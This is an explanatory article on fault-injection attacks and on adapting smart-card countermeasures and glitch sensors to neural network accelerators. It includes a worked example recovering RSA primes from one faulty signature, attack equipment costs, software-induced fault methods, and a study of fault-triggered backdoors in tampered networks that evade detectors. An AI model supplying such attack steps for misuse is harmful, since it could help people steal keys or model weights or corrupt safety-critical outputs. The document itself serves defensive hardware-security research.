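# Transferring smart-card fault countermeasures to neural network accelerators

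## Fault attacks, smart cards and neural network accelerators

Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a chip so that it stores or computes a wrong value or skips a step. The attacker may briefly drop the supply voltage, add an extra clock pulse, fire an electromagnetic pulse at the package or shine a laser on the silicon. The chip normally keeps working afterwards, and the attacker exploits the wrong result or the skipped security check.

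Makers of smart cards, the chips in bank cards, SIM cards and passports, have hardened their products against such attacks since the late 1990s. Neural network accelerators, which came later, are chips, or blocks on larger chips, that run neural network arithmetic in parallel. They are used in phones, cars, cameras and data centres. They are made of the same transistors and memory cells as smart cards, so the same disturbances corrupt them. It is less clear whether the same defences work, because an accelerator does far more arithmetic over a much larger piece of silicon, and its owner has different assets to protect.

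Faults also occur in chips without an attack. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Guide to Fault Attacks* (Bar-El, Choukri and colleagues, 2004) traces the study of faults to the 1970s, when engineers noticed that radioactive particles caused errors in chips and the aerospace industry began to worry about its electronics. A cosmic ray and a laser pulse can cause the same bit flip, but an attacker can choose when and sometimes where to cause it, and can try again.

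### How a disturbance becomes a fault

In a digital chip, signals pass through a block of logic gates between clock ticks, and at each tick a row of registers (small storage cells) captures whatever has arrived at the far end. Designers choose a clock slow enough for the slowest signal. Suppose that signal needs 0.9 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every 1.0. If the supply voltage dips, every gate switches more slowly, and if the signal then needs 1.1 nanoseconds, the register captures an old or half-finished value. A clock glitch causes the same error by making the tick come early while the gates keep their speed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey for beginners, therefore treat the two as one method and cite experiments in which clock and voltage glitches produced identical faults. Signals on the longest paths are the first to arrive late. In an adder, those are usually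 the paths that carry into the high-order bits, so a timing fault tends to damage the bits that most affect the result.

Electromagnetic pulses come from a small coil just above the chip. The changing magnetic field induces currents in the chip's wiring, but how these currents cause faults is less settled. One explanation is again missed timing, and another is that the pulse disturbs the registers as they capture data. Liu and colleagues report evidence that both can happen in the same attack. A laser can cause a fault without delaying any signal. Giraud and Thiebeauld, in *A Survey on Fault Attacks*, describe how silicon absorbs the light, which frees electrons and creates a small local current. This current may change the value of a memory cell or gate at that spot.

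The supply voltage and clock reach the whole chip, so a glitch in either disturbs everything at once, and the attacker can choose when the fault occurs but has little control over where. An electromagnetic coil disturbs a region whose size depends on the coil and the chip beneath it. A laser can target a single bit, but the attacker must first open the package so that light can reach the chip.

| Disturbance | Typical fault | Where it acts | Equipment cost, estimate of Liu and colleagues |
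|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | Missed timing, altered or skipped instructions | Whole chip | $50 to $600 |
| Clock glitch | Missed timing, altered or skipped instructions | Everything on that clock | $50 to $600 |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Missed timing, flipped bits | The region under the coil | $4,000 to over $10,000 |
| Laser | Flipped bits, precisely placed | One spot, down to a single bit | $500 to over $50,000 |

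Most analyses of fault attacks ignore the physics and work with a short list of effects. Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, give the usual ones: a chosen bit flips, a chosen bit is set to 1 or 0, a byte takes a random value, a stored value sticks, or the processor skips an instruction. A skipped instruction is often the result of a flipped bit. A processor reads each instruction as a few bytes, and if a fault changes one of them, the processor carries out a different instruction in place of the intended one, which might be a call to the routine that checks a PIN. If the damaged byte holds an address or an operand, the processor performs the intended operation on the wrong data.

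Faults also differ in how long they last. An error in a register is usually gone within a few steps, but an error in stored data stays until something overwrites it. An error in a neural network's weights can last for days, because a device may load the weights once and keep using them.

### Why smart cards had to respond

A smart card holds a secret key that the person carrying the card must not be able to read. The key is hard to protect because the attacker can own the card, take it home and destroy several others for practice. A contact card also draws its power and clock signal from whatever reader the attacker plugs it into.

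Pay-television pirates were early users of fault attacks on smart cards. Nagpal (2024), in lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, describes how broadcasters in the early 2000s remotely disabled pirated cards by inserting an endless loop into the start-up code. Pirates responded with a device called an "unlooper", which glitched the card at the moment of the jump. The processor then moved on to the next instruction instead of repeating the loop, and the card worked again.

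In 1996 three researchers at the American company Bellcore announced that a computation error could reveal a secret key. *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001) gives the full account. Its best-known example concerns RSA, the signature scheme widely used on smart cards.

An RSA signer has two secret primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N* and an exponent *e*. The signer also has a secret exponent *d*, and raising a number to the power *d* modulo *N* reverses raising it to the power *e*. The signature on a message *x* is *S = x^d mod N*, the remainder when *x^d* is divided by *N*, and anyone can check it by confirming that *S^e mod N* equals *x*. Anyone who can factor *N* can compute *d* and forge signatures. Most implementations compute one half-size signature modulo *p* and another modulo *q*, then combine them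 with the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about four times faster than computing *S* directly.

Take *p* = 11 and *q* = 13, so *N* = 143, with *e* = 7 and *d* = 103. The message is *x* = 9.

1. The card computes *S₁* = 9^103 mod 11 = 3 and *S₂* = 9^103 mod 13 = 9.
2. It joins them with two fixed constants, 78 and 66. The first leaves remainder 1 on division by 11 and 0 on division by 13, and the second does the reverse. So *S* = 78·3 + 66·9 = 828, which is 113 modulo 143. This is the correct signature.
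3. The attacker has the card sign the same message again and disturbs it during the first half. One bit of *S₁* flips, turning 3 (binary 011) into 7 (binary 111). The card outputs 78·7 + 66·9 = 1140, which is 139 modulo 143.
4. The attacker subtracts: 139 − 113 = 26. The greatest common divisor of 26 and 143 is 13, which is *q*. Dividing 143 by 13 gives *p*.

The two signatures agree modulo 13, because that half of the computation was correct, and disagree modulo 11. Their difference is therefore a multiple of 13 but not of 11, so its greatest common divisor with 143 is 13. Any error in one half is enough, regardless of which bits flipped or how many, and greatest common divisors are quick to compute even for numbers with hundreds of digits. The mathematician Arjen Lenstra soon removed the need for the correct signature. Raising the faulty signature to the public exponent gives 139^7 mod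 143 = 61. Subtracting the known message leaves 52, and the greatest common divisor of 52 and 143 is again 13.

Boneh and colleagues stressed that their attacks were theoretical, and thought that the sensors already in most cards probably made useful faults more expensive than they were worth. Practical attacks soon undermined that assessment. Giraud and Thiebeauld report that Sergei Skorobogatov and Ross Anderson flipped a memory bit in an old, unprotected chip with a photographer's flash lamp. Giraud and Thiebeauld also used a camera flash to recover a secret key from an unprotected software version of the DES cipher.

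Ciphers such as DES have no primes to expose, so attackers use differential fault analysis, which recovers a secret key by comparing correct and faulty outputs. In each round, DES mixes the data with part of the key and sends the result through eight small substitution tables. The attacker obtains two encryptions of the same message, one correct and one with a fault just before the last round. From these, the attacker can work out how the inputs of one table differed and how its outputs differed. Only some of the 64 possible inputs fit both differences. Each further faulty output rules out more candidates until one is left. Since the attacker knows the data that was mixed with the key, that input reveals six bits of the key. The eight tables together reveal 48 bits, and the attacker can easily try every value of the remaining eight bits. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who published the method,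 needed between 50 and 200 faulty outputs. The camera-flash attack needed two, because each flash disturbed whole bytes and revealed more at once. Two are also enough for AES, the successor to DES.

Fault attacks on smart cards can target a program's decisions as well as keys. *Dynamic Fault Injection Countermeasure*, by Barbu, Andouard and Giraud of the card maker Oberthur, describes an electronic wallet whose program adds money if a variable is true and deducts it if the variable is false. The card's programming language treats any nonzero value as true, so a fault that puts almost any value into that variable during a purchase credits the buyer. Similarly, if a comparison routine returns zero for "equal", a fault that forces its result to zero makes the card accept a wrong PIN. Barbu and colleagues describe 1996 as the year when the industry could no longer rely only on strong ciphers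 and resistance to malicious software.

The defences that card makers assembled fall roughly into these groups:

- Sensors detect a supply voltage or clock outside its permitted range, while filters and regulators smooth out small disturbances before they reach the logic.
- Light detectors and metal layers above the circuits make laser attacks harder.
- Spatial redundancy computes a result on two or more copies of a circuit and compares; temporal redundancy computes it two or more times on one circuit.
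- A reverse check runs the result backwards, as when a card verifies its own RSA signature with the short public exponent before releasing it.
- Error-detecting codes carry extra bits along with a number, so that most corrupted values no longer match their extra bits.
- Checksums and authentication tags (short values computed with a secret key) reveal changes to stored keys, programs and balances.
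- Infective computation spreads any fault through the rest of the calculation, so that the output is useless to the attacker even without an explicit check.
- Hardened control logic repeats decisive tests and represents "accept" and "refuse" by values that a single flipped bit cannot turn into each other.
- Random delays and dummy instructions make it hard to hit the right moment.
- After detecting a fault the card can reset, erase its keys, disable itself for good or, as Barbu and colleagues propose, switch to a slower mode with more checks.

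These countermeasures make programs larger and slower. In an example from Barbu and colleagues, protecting one "if" statement against an attacker who can inject two faults adds 30 bytes and six instructions, and running a comparison three times triples its duration. They reasonably ask why honest customers should wait longer because of a few dishonest ones. Giraud and Thiebeauld conclude that a mixture of hardware and software measures gives the best security for the money. A card does little computation and finishes in a fraction of a second, so even doubling its work is often acceptable.

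### The parts of an accelerator

A neural network is a series of layers, each with its own table of numbers called weights. To compute one output, a layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. With inputs 2, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, the running sum goes to 1, then 0, then 0.75. Each step, a multiplication and an addition to the running sum, is called a multiply-accumulate. ResNet-50, a common image classifier used in many fault experiments, needs around four billion multiply-accumulates to process one picture.

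An accelerator does many of these steps at once. The weights of a large network do not fit on the chip, so they are stored in external memory, on separate chips nearby. On-chip buffers hold the weights needed next and the activations, which are the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. The buffers feed the multiply-accumulate array, a grid of small identical units. Activation units then apply a simple function to each sum (the most common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and usually rescale and round the result. A control sequencer coordinates this work by setting addresses, starting transfers and signalling to the array which layer it is working on. An output stage turns the last row of numbers into an answer, often by picking the class with the highest score. Many chips also contain a root of trust, a small processor or block that holds keys and checks firmware before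 the rest of the chip runs. This part most resembles a smart card, and card defences can be used there nearly unchanged.

Tajik and Ganji (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, count three families of accelerator hardware: graphics processors (GPUs), chips whose circuits the customer defines (FPGAs), and custom designs such as Google's Tensor Processing Units. The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB device, contains one of the few commercial accelerators whose behaviour under faults researchers have publicly mapped. It combines a few control processors with sixteen vector processors, dedicated neural compute engines and on-die memory. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, point out that the device has no published debug interface for reading its internal state. A host computer sends it a model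 and a picture and gets numbers back.

Accelerators are much larger than smart-card chips and do many more calculations at once. A card chip measures a few square millimetres, while the die in the Intel stick is about 8 by 8 millimetres and Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, covers 814 square millimetres. A card has one small processor, perhaps with a helper circuit for cryptography, whereas Google's first Tensor Processing Unit already had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units in one grid. A fault in a card's processor damages the single task the card is running, but a voltage glitch on an accelerator can damage thousands of sums at once. A localised pulse may hit any of thousands of near-identical units, most of which are working on something unimportant.

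Power differs even more. The standard for contact cards allows a 5-volt card at most 60 milliamperes, or 0.3 watts, while the H100 can draw 700 watts. When a large layer starts, much of the H100's array begins switching at once, so the current jumps and the chip itself pulls the supply voltage down. A sudden voltage dip, which is suspicious on a card, may therefore be part of normal operation on an accelerator.

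### Keys, weights and correct answers

Tajik and Ganji begin their comparison with the assets an attacker might target. Cryptographic hardware usually has one, the secret key, and under Kerckhoffs's principle everything else about the design may be public. An accelerator has more. Its weights may represent months of training, and the network's structure, meaning the number and types of its layers, is often a trade secret. Inputs and stored reference data, such as fingerprints on a phone or a patient's scans, can be private. Correct output is also an asset, since an attacker who makes a car misread a road sign has succeeded even without learning anything.

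Ciphers are designed so that a key with one wrong bit decrypts to nonsense, but a neural network can still work when its weights are slightly wrong. If the original scores a picture 7.2 for "cat" and 3.1 for "dog", a copy whose weights are all slightly off might score it 7.0 and 3.3 and still answer "cat". A thief who wants a working product needs the copy to agree with the original on most inputs, and can close some of the gap by retraining it on the original's answers. Approximate recovery can therefore suffice, and a defence that spoils only the last few digits of the leaked values may not help the owner much. Near-exact recovery is also possible, at least in simulation. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) describes an earlier method that flips the signs of intermediate values and works out the weights from the changed outputs, with errors of around one part in ten trillion.

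A smart card must catch practically every fault, because one faulty RSA signature is enough to reveal the key. Stealing a neural network's weights generally takes many faulty answers, so a chip that detects some of them may be able to react in time. Protecting the correctness of answers is the reverse of the card's problem, because the harm occurs as soon as someone acts on a wrong answer. Infective computation protects a key by corrupting the output, which does not help a car that needs that output. An ineffective fault leaves the output unchanged but can still reveal something about the data to an attacker.

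### Harmless faults and ruinous ones

Neural networks have a reputation for tolerating errors, for several reasons. If a fault changes a negative sum but leaves it negative, the activation unit still replaces it with zero. If the sum changes by less than the rounding step, rounding removes the difference. An error in one small term barely changes a sum of a thousand terms. The output stage usually just selects the highest score, so every score can shift somewhat without changing the answer. Tajik and Ganji only partly accept this view, because the tolerance depends on the size, structure and training of the network, and small networks may have little of it.

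The damage a fault does depends heavily on the chip's number format. The 32-bit floating-point format stores a sign, an 8-bit exponent *E* and a fraction, and a number's magnitude is the fraction part times 2^(*E* − 127). The weight 0.5 has *E* = 126. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes *E* to 254 and the weight to about 1.7 × 10^38, which dominates every sum it enters. Errors in 8-bit integers are much smaller. Flipping the top bit of the weight 5 gives −123, which is a bad error but still within the format's normal range of −128 to 127.

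Breier and colleagues physically tested this in their number-format study. They stored pieces of four image classifiers in a separate 4-megabyte memory chip, hit the chip with one electromagnetic pulse, read the damaged weights back and measured accuracy with the damaged piece in place. With floating-point weights, nearly every network fell to about the level of random guessing, which is 0.1% on a task with a thousand classes. Many damaged bytes had turned into all ones or nearly so, which in floating point produces very large values or the special marker for "not a number", and that marker carries through every later sum. The 8-bit version of the network VGG-11 did far better, keeping about 70% top-1 accuracy (the share of pictures for which its first choice is right) in the summary figure.

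That 70% holds only when the pulse damages the middle of the network, where accuracy was 68.14%, against 68.19% for the intact model. Accuracy fell to 0.15% when the pulse hit the first layers and to 54% when it hit the last ones. VGG-11 is also very large for its age, with about three quarters of its weights in one layer that has a lot of redundancy. Its 8-bit version filled the memory chip 32 times over, so each pulse could affect only about 3% of it. The 8-bit ResNet-18 filled the chip just three times, and its accuracy collapsed wherever the pulse hit. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because VGG-11 in 32-bit floating point filled the chip 127 times and still failed when a pulse reached less than 1% of its weights. The number format therefore matters too, but the 8-bit format doesn't protect the early layers. The study also covered only weights stored in a plain memory chip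 without error correction, with no accelerator running.

The best evidence on a working accelerator comes from Kučerák and colleagues, who fired single pulses at the Intel stick. For each of three networks, they fired 256 pulses during computation and 256 just before it. Of the 1,536 pulses, 736 changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, 109 lowered it somewhat, 378 made it collapse and 313 made the device hang. The researchers had chosen the spot because pulses there caused trouble, so these shares don't show how often a random disturbance would do harm. Some of the pulses that left accuracy nearly unchanged may have caused no fault, so those results don't prove that the network absorbed one.

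In the 378 collapses, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. In some cases the scores looked normal but the device favoured a few classes. In others the scores hit the largest number the chip could represent, and every picture got the same label. Either way, the host computer received a reply that looked valid. Pulses also caused collapses when the device was idle with the model already loaded, so checking the weights only at loading time would miss these faults. Kučerák and colleagues think the pulses damaged the loaded weights, the compiled instructions or the chip's settings, but they could not see inside the chip to tell which. This matters to a defender because a check on the weights would miss a fault in the instructions.

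An attacker can also exploit the harmlessness of small faults. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, suppose that someone has tampered with a network before delivery by poisoning its training data or editing its weights. The tampered network still behaves normally, and their versions classified 99.4% of handwritten digits and 84.4% of small photographs correctly. But when a fault pushes one particular byte of the network's intermediate results to a high value, the network outputs the class the attacker chose, whatever the picture shows. In the hardware tests, this worked every time the intended fault occurred. Electromagnetic pulses produced that fault in 6% to 20% of attempts, and voltage glitches on the convolution code, the core arithmetic of an image network, produced it nearly always.

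The same single-byte fault had no effect on an ordinary network. The input image doesn't reveal the backdoor either, and when the switch was in the second layer, only one of four common backdoor detectors caught it for digits and none caught it for photographs. Hommes and colleagues tested only small networks on a microcontroller, and the attack requires access to both the model and the device. Even so, it is risky for designers to protect mainly against large faults and assume the network will absorb small ones, because one faulty byte is enough to activate the backdoor in a tampered model.

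### Who can reach the chip

How much any defence is worth depends on who can get at the chip and by what means. Three settings cover most cases.

In the first case, the attacker has the device in hand, as with a smart card. This also applies to phones, cameras, drones and cars. Tajik and Ganji give the example of a competitor who buys a self-driving car and then has unlimited time with the accelerator inside. The attacker can use every disturbance described above and can practise on identical devices until an attempt works.

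Most people never come near a data-centre chip, but technicians, contractors and suppliers do. *AFarePart* (2025), a design study on dividing networks between accelerators so that they tolerate faults, names insiders and malicious vendors among the sources of deliberate faults. Such people have little time with the machine, the chip sits under a heat sink in a running server, and opening its package for a laser would be hard to hide, so voltage glitches are the more likely attack. Breier and Hou note that researchers used voltage glitches from a circuit board costing about $30 to break the security enclaves of Intel and AMD processors (protected areas that even the machine's owner should not be able to enter), though they needed deep knowledge of the chips. An insider could also gain more from a data-centre chip, because it may hold the weights of a model that was very expensive to train.

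The remaining setting is a shared chip that the attacker reaches only through software, as an ordinary customer or as a program on the same phone. Some processors let software adjust their voltage and clock frequency to save energy, and Breier and Hou describe an attack called CLKSCREW that used these controls to push a phone's processor beyond its safe limits. On an FPGA shared by several customers, one customer can load circuits that deliberately waste power. These circuits have no connection to another customer's network, but they draw on the same supply, and the dip in voltage causes timing faults in that network. Software can also flip bits in external memory by repeatedly reading nearby rows. Tajik and Ganji found in 2020 that most such attacks had targeted ordinary processors and that nobody had yet tried them on GPUs, whose secret scheduling rules make it hard to know what runs where.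 Hommes and colleagues cite memory attacks on GPUs since then. A software attacker has little control over where the fault occurs, but can repeat the attempt thousands of times remotely. Light sensors and shields don't help against these attacks, but voltage sensors and memory checks matter as much as they do on a smart card.

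## Sensors for voltage, clock and electromagnetic glitches

A glitch sensor is a small circuit that raises an alarm when the supply voltage, the clock or the speed of the logic leaves its normal range. It measures operating conditions, not the results of the computation, so its size doesn't depend on how much arithmetic the chip does. This is its main advantage on an accelerator, where repeating the arithmetic would take a lot of extra time or hardware. However, the sensor can raise an alarm when no result is wrong, and it can miss a glitch that affects only a distant part of the chip.

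### Voltage monitors

The most direct sensor compares the supply voltage with a constant reference. Analog Bits, which licenses ready-made circuits to chip designers, offers one for TSMC's 3-nanometre process. It generates its own reference and signals when the supply crosses a level the customer chooses. It needs no clock, so a clock glitch cannot stop it.

A fixed level catches deep dips, but a brief, shallow one may never reach it. Other detectors therefore respond to how fast the voltage changes. A patent from the USPTO (2025), the American patent office, describes the parts of a detector for sudden rises, which would work together like this:

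1. A filter smooths the supply and feeds a small logic circuit, so this circuit's own supply hardly moves during a glitch.
2. A capacitor connects the unfiltered supply to the circuit's input, and a resistor connects that input to ground. While the supply is steady, the capacitor passes no current and the resistor holds the input at zero.
3. When the supply jumps, the capacitor passes the jump to the input before the resistor can drain it away.
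4. The circuit switches and sets a latch, a one-bit store that keeps the alarm after the glitch has gone.

*A 54µW Design-Agnostic Clock, Voltage, and EM-Pulse Fault-Injection Attack Detection* (Ray, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar voltage detector, built next to a small cipher core in a 65-nanometre test chip. When the researchers lowered the supply by 200 millivolts for 4 nanoseconds, every 500 nanoseconds, the detector raised an alarm 900 picoseconds after the start of a dip, which is less than one cycle of a 1-gigahertz clock. An electromagnetic pulse of 1.5 watts caused three dips in quick succession, and the detector flagged all three. The circuit covers 0.0015 square millimetres and uses 1.27 microwatts.

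Simpler monitors give less protection. Many microcontrollers have a brown-out detector, which resets the chip when its supply voltage drops too low. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, notes in its catalogue of defences for embedded devices that such detectors made attacks harder, but that attackers have bypassed them by carefully tuning the glitch.

### Delay lines and replica circuits

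Voltage and clock glitches mostly do harm by making signals arrive late, so a sensor can measure lateness directly. A replica circuit contains a path slightly slower than the slowest path in the protected logic, and this path should therefore fail first. Intel has shipped one since its 12th-generation Core processors. Nemiroff and Tokunaga (2022), in *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection*, explain the design:

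1. A register called the launch flop changes its output at the clock tick.
2. The new value travels along two paths. One is short, and the other runs through a chain of gates whose delay is adjustable.
3. A gate at the far end compares the two paths and outputs 1 if they differ.
4. At the next tick, a second register captures the comparison. If the slow signal has arrived, the two ends agree and the register stores 0. If a voltage dip has slowed the chain, or the tick has come early, they differ and the register stores 1, which is the alarm.

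Suppose the clock ticks every 1.0 nanoseconds, the slowest real path takes 0.90 and the chain takes 0.95. A dip that slows every gate by 8% stretches the real path to 0.97 nanoseconds, which is still in time. The chain now takes 1.03, which is longer than the clock period, so the alarm goes off before the logic fails.

The right length for the chain differs from chip to chip because gate speed varies. Intel's factory equipment measures each part at its normal voltage, subtracts an amount common to the whole product and burns the resulting delay setting into the chip. With the first calibration, which gave a setting of 84, the sensor missed some glitches that were strong enough to matter but too weak to crash the chip. Raising the setting to 92 widened the range it caught. Intel changed the calibration, and new parts then detected glitches of every length tested, with no false alarms. The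 security company Riscure attacked the finished parts with clock, voltage and electromagnetic glitches and reported that the sensor had detected every successful one. Nemiroff and Tokunaga call the circuit small but give neither its area nor the number of attack attempts.

Such sensors can themselves fail when clock edges come too close together, because their registers and comparison gate need time to work. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, Askeland, Nikova and Nikov built three detectors of this kind on an FPGA, including one equivalent to Intel's, and found clock glitches that caused faults without triggering an alarm. The attack requires fine control over the clock. Many large chips generate their fast clock internally, which makes it harder for an outsider to shape individual edges, but designers still have to test the sensor's limits.

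Delay chains take up little area, but their relative power overhead can be much larger. Zhang reports a clock-glitch detector for a DES cipher circuit that added 0.058% to the hardware and 4.5% to the power.

Some sensors output a number instead of a yes or no. A time-to-digital converter sends a signal down a delay line and records how far it travels in one clock cycle. The signal travels less far when the voltage is low. Karimi, Viera and Zaarour propose using these readings to detect electromagnetic injection. *GUARD*, a detector in a 28-nanometre chip, uses a pair of converters to detect clock and voltage glitches. Numerical readings suit an accelerator because its designers can record them during normal operation and choose the threshold afterwards. But the readings also vary with the chip's activity, so on a shared accelerator they could reveal something about another customer's network.

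### Ring oscillators

A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The signal comes back inverted after each pass, so the loop never settles. Its frequency depends on how fast the gates switch, which depends on the supply voltage. The patent application *Voltage Glitch Detection In Integrated Circuit* describes a clock whose speed follows the supply voltage in this way, with a counter to reveal changes in that speed.

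Counting works poorly for short glitches. A 2-gigahertz ring completes 20 cycles in 10 nanoseconds. A dip that slows it by 10% for the whole period lowers the count to 18, but if the dip lasts only 1 nanosecond, the ring loses a fifth of a cycle and the count may not change. A phase-locked loop is more sensitive. It continually adjusts its own oscillator to keep it in step with the ring's output. A pulse that strikes near the ring shifts the ring's timing, so the two oscillators fall out of step and the loop's lock signal drops, which serves as the alarm.

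The most quoted figures for a sensor on neural network hardware come from *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the sign-flipping method of recovering weights. *SNIFF* suggests placing a sensor above the network's circuits to detect sudden voltage changes on the chip's surface, and lists ring oscillators with phase-locked loops as one option. It gives an area overhead of 1.1% and detection rates of 97% for laser injections and 100% for electromagnetic injections. These figures come from a 2019 book chapter on protecting cipher hardware and were not measured on a neural network. The paper also warns that the detection rate depends on the attacker's equipment.

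### Clock detectors

A chip needs a second source of timing to detect a glitch in its clock. *An FLL-Based Clock Glitch Detector for Security Circuits* (Song, Tell and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector in which a frequency-locked loop holds an internal clock at a fixed multiple of the system clock's frequency, between 16 and 36. Four time-shifted copies of this faster clock sample the system clock 64 to 144 times per cycle. A healthy cycle sampled 64 times gives about 32 ones followed by 32 zeros. The detector raises an alarm if a run is too short or if there is an extra run.

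In a 5-nanometre process, the detector by Song and colleagues picks up changes as small as 3.125% of a 40-megahertz clock cycle, or about 0.8 nanoseconds. *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, by Maji, Lee and colleagues, gives the detector's area as 0.0048 square millimetres. The method is hard to scale to faster clocks, because sampling a 1-gigahertz clock 64 times per cycle would need 64 billion samples a second, so it suits the slow clock of a root of trust far better than that of a multiply-accumulate array. The accelerator by Maji, Lee and colleagues uses a cipher as the sensor instead.

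*Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) describes a detector that needs no fast clock. When the chip starts, a delay-locked loop adjusts an internal delay until it matches the length of a clock pulse. The circuit then compares every pulse with that delay and raises an alarm if the pulse ends outside an acceptance window. In a 65-nanometre chip, it worked at clock speeds from 2 megahertz to 1.26 gigahertz. One monitor checks only the high half of the clock and detects nine of twelve basic glitch shapes, so full coverage requires two monitors. Because the internal delay also changes with the supply voltage, the monitor detected voltage dips of 120 millivolts lasting 9 nanoseconds. To test electromagnetic attacks, the team injected radio-frequency noise into the supply because it lacked the equipment to fire pulses.

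Ray and colleagues object that a clock detector may miss a voltage or electromagnetic glitch that corrupts data without disturbing the clock. The 120-millivolt result partly addresses this objection. The objection is stronger for very short dips, because a delay line several nanoseconds long barely slows when the voltage drops for half a nanosecond. But a dip that short also adds little delay to a long path in the protected logic. Their own clock detector converts pulse length into a voltage by charging an amplifier while the clock is high. It caught every added or missing pulse they tried. It missed certain changes in pulse length or timing every time in 100 trials, at widths that they say affect the cipher core less, but an accelerator's logic could be sensitive to different widths.

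| Detector | Where it was tested | Result | Area and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage detector of Ray and colleagues | 65 nm test chip with a cipher core | Flagged 200 mV, 4 ns dips and a 1.5 W electromagnetic pulse | 0.0015 mm², 1.27 µW |
| Clock detector of Ray and colleagues | Same chip | Caught all added and missing pulses, missed some changes in pulse length or timing | 0.00225 mm², 53 µW at 100 MHz |
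| Delay-locked monitor of He and colleagues | 65 nm test chip | A pair caught all 12 clock glitch shapes with a suitable window; also caught 120 mV, 9 ns dips | 0.0015 mm², 0.49 mW each |
| Frequency-locked detector of Song and colleagues | 5 nm circuit | Detects clock changes from 3.125% of a 40 MHz cycle | 0.0048 mm², 0.8 mW |
| Hardware sensor in *SNIFF* | Cipher hardware | 97% of laser and 100% of electromagnetic injections | 1.1% extra area |
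| Delay chain of Zhang | DES cipher circuit | Detected clock glitches, no rate given | 0.058% extra hardware, 4.5% extra power |
| Tunable replica of Nemiroff and Tokunaga | Security processor for Intel's 12th-generation Core | Voltage glitches at all tested lengths | Not given |

### Droops from ordinary work

None of the circuits in the table shares a power supply with a large multiply-accumulate array. A sensor that shares one must distinguish attacks from the voltage droops the array normally causes when a large layer starts.

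An accelerator might run at 0.80 volts, droop to 0.72 volts at worst in ordinary use, and begin to fail at 0.68 volts. The sensor must then trip within the 40 millivolt margin between 0.72 and 0.68 volts. A threshold of 0.73 volts would cause alarms during normal work, and a threshold of 0.67 volts would let an attacker cause faults without tripping the sensor. Calibration errors, ageing, temperature and voltage differences across the die all reduce the margin. A smart card with the same supply voltage and failure point, but an ordinary droop of only 10 millivolts, would have a margin of 110 millivolts. Accelerator designers also have a reason to shrink the margin, because running closer to the failure point saves energy.

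An attacker can also exploit the droops. In this example, causing a fault takes a glitch of 120 millivolts when the supply is at 0.80 volts, but only 40 millivolts during the worst droop. A sensor that responds only to sudden external changes might miss such a small glitch, whereas a replica circuit measures how much the droop and the glitch together slow the gates, which is what causes the fault.

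He and colleagues measured how the width of the acceptance window affects detection. They injected clock glitches 500 picoseconds wide in twelve shapes, 100 times for each shape and setting. With a window of 400 picoseconds or less, the pair of monitors caught all twelve shapes. At 500 picoseconds or more, it could not distinguish eight of them from ordinary clock jitter. A narrow window is safer against attacks but more likely to react to noise, and the team had to choose the width carefully even for a noisy laboratory supply. The patent *Fully digital glitch detection mechanism with process and temperature compensation* describes the same trade-off between security and filtering out natural supply noise.

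False alarms also become more frequent as the number of readings grows. A thousand sensors that each take one reading per cycle at 1 gigahertz take a trillion readings a second. If one reading in 10^15 is a false alarm, the chip raises one about every 17 minutes. Limiting false alarms to one a year would require an error rate of about one in 3 × 10^19 readings, and an operator with thousands of chips would want a lower rate still. A hundred laboratory trials are far too few to show that sensors meet such a rate.

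Designers could raise an alarm only when neighbouring sensors detect a glitch together or when it lasts several cycles, but they would then miss more short, local pulses. An accelerator has an advantage over a general-purpose processor because its control sequencer starts the layers in a known order and could loosen the sensor thresholds just before a large layer begins. However, an attacker who learned the schedule would then time glitches for those moments.

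### Changing voltages, frequencies and domains

Accelerators change their voltage and frequency on purpose, to save energy or stay cool. A fixed voltage threshold cannot work at both 0.9 and 0.7 volts, so the chip has to adjust the sensor's threshold with each change. If software makes that adjustment, an attacker who takes over the software may be able to weaken the sensor too. He and colleagues cite a 2023 attack, called Lightning, that used a GPU's voltage and frequency controls to inject faults into neural network computations.

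Replica circuits adapt more easily because they compare gate speed with the clock. When both slow down together, signals still arrive in time. But Nemiroff and Tokunaga admit that their circuit doesn't detect an attack that raises voltage and frequency together. He et al. argue that no timing fault occurs when the two match. This holds only if every path speeds up as much as the replica. Long wires and memory cells respond to voltage differently from simple gates, so a real path can fail while the replica still works.

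A sensor that adjusts itself automatically could also miss a slow attack. He and colleagues' monitor keeps retuning itself so that slow changes don't set it off. It raised no alarm while the chip warmed from −40 to 125 degrees Celsius at two degrees a minute, but it did when a hot-air tool heated the chip within seconds. If software lowered the voltage slowly, the monitor could keep adjusting without raising an alarm until the protected logic failed. Their tests don't include that case. Designers could reject delay settings outside a permitted range for each frequency.

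An accelerator has several power and clock domains, which are sections with their own supply or clock. The memory interface, control processors and multiply-accumulate array may each be a separate domain. A sensor measures only the supply and clock that reach it, so each domain needs at least one sensor, with thresholds suited to each operating point.

### Local pulses and the number of sensors

One sensor per domain may still be too few. MITRE warns that finely targeted electromagnetic attacks can bypass a single chip-wide detector, and recommends placing several within the chip. *Securing the IOT against Fault Injection Attacks using Digital Sensors* (Nabhan, Dutertre and colleagues, 2022) describes plans for a mesh of sensors for small connected devices. An accelerator needs many more sensors than the handful a smart-card chip needs, because its die is much larger.

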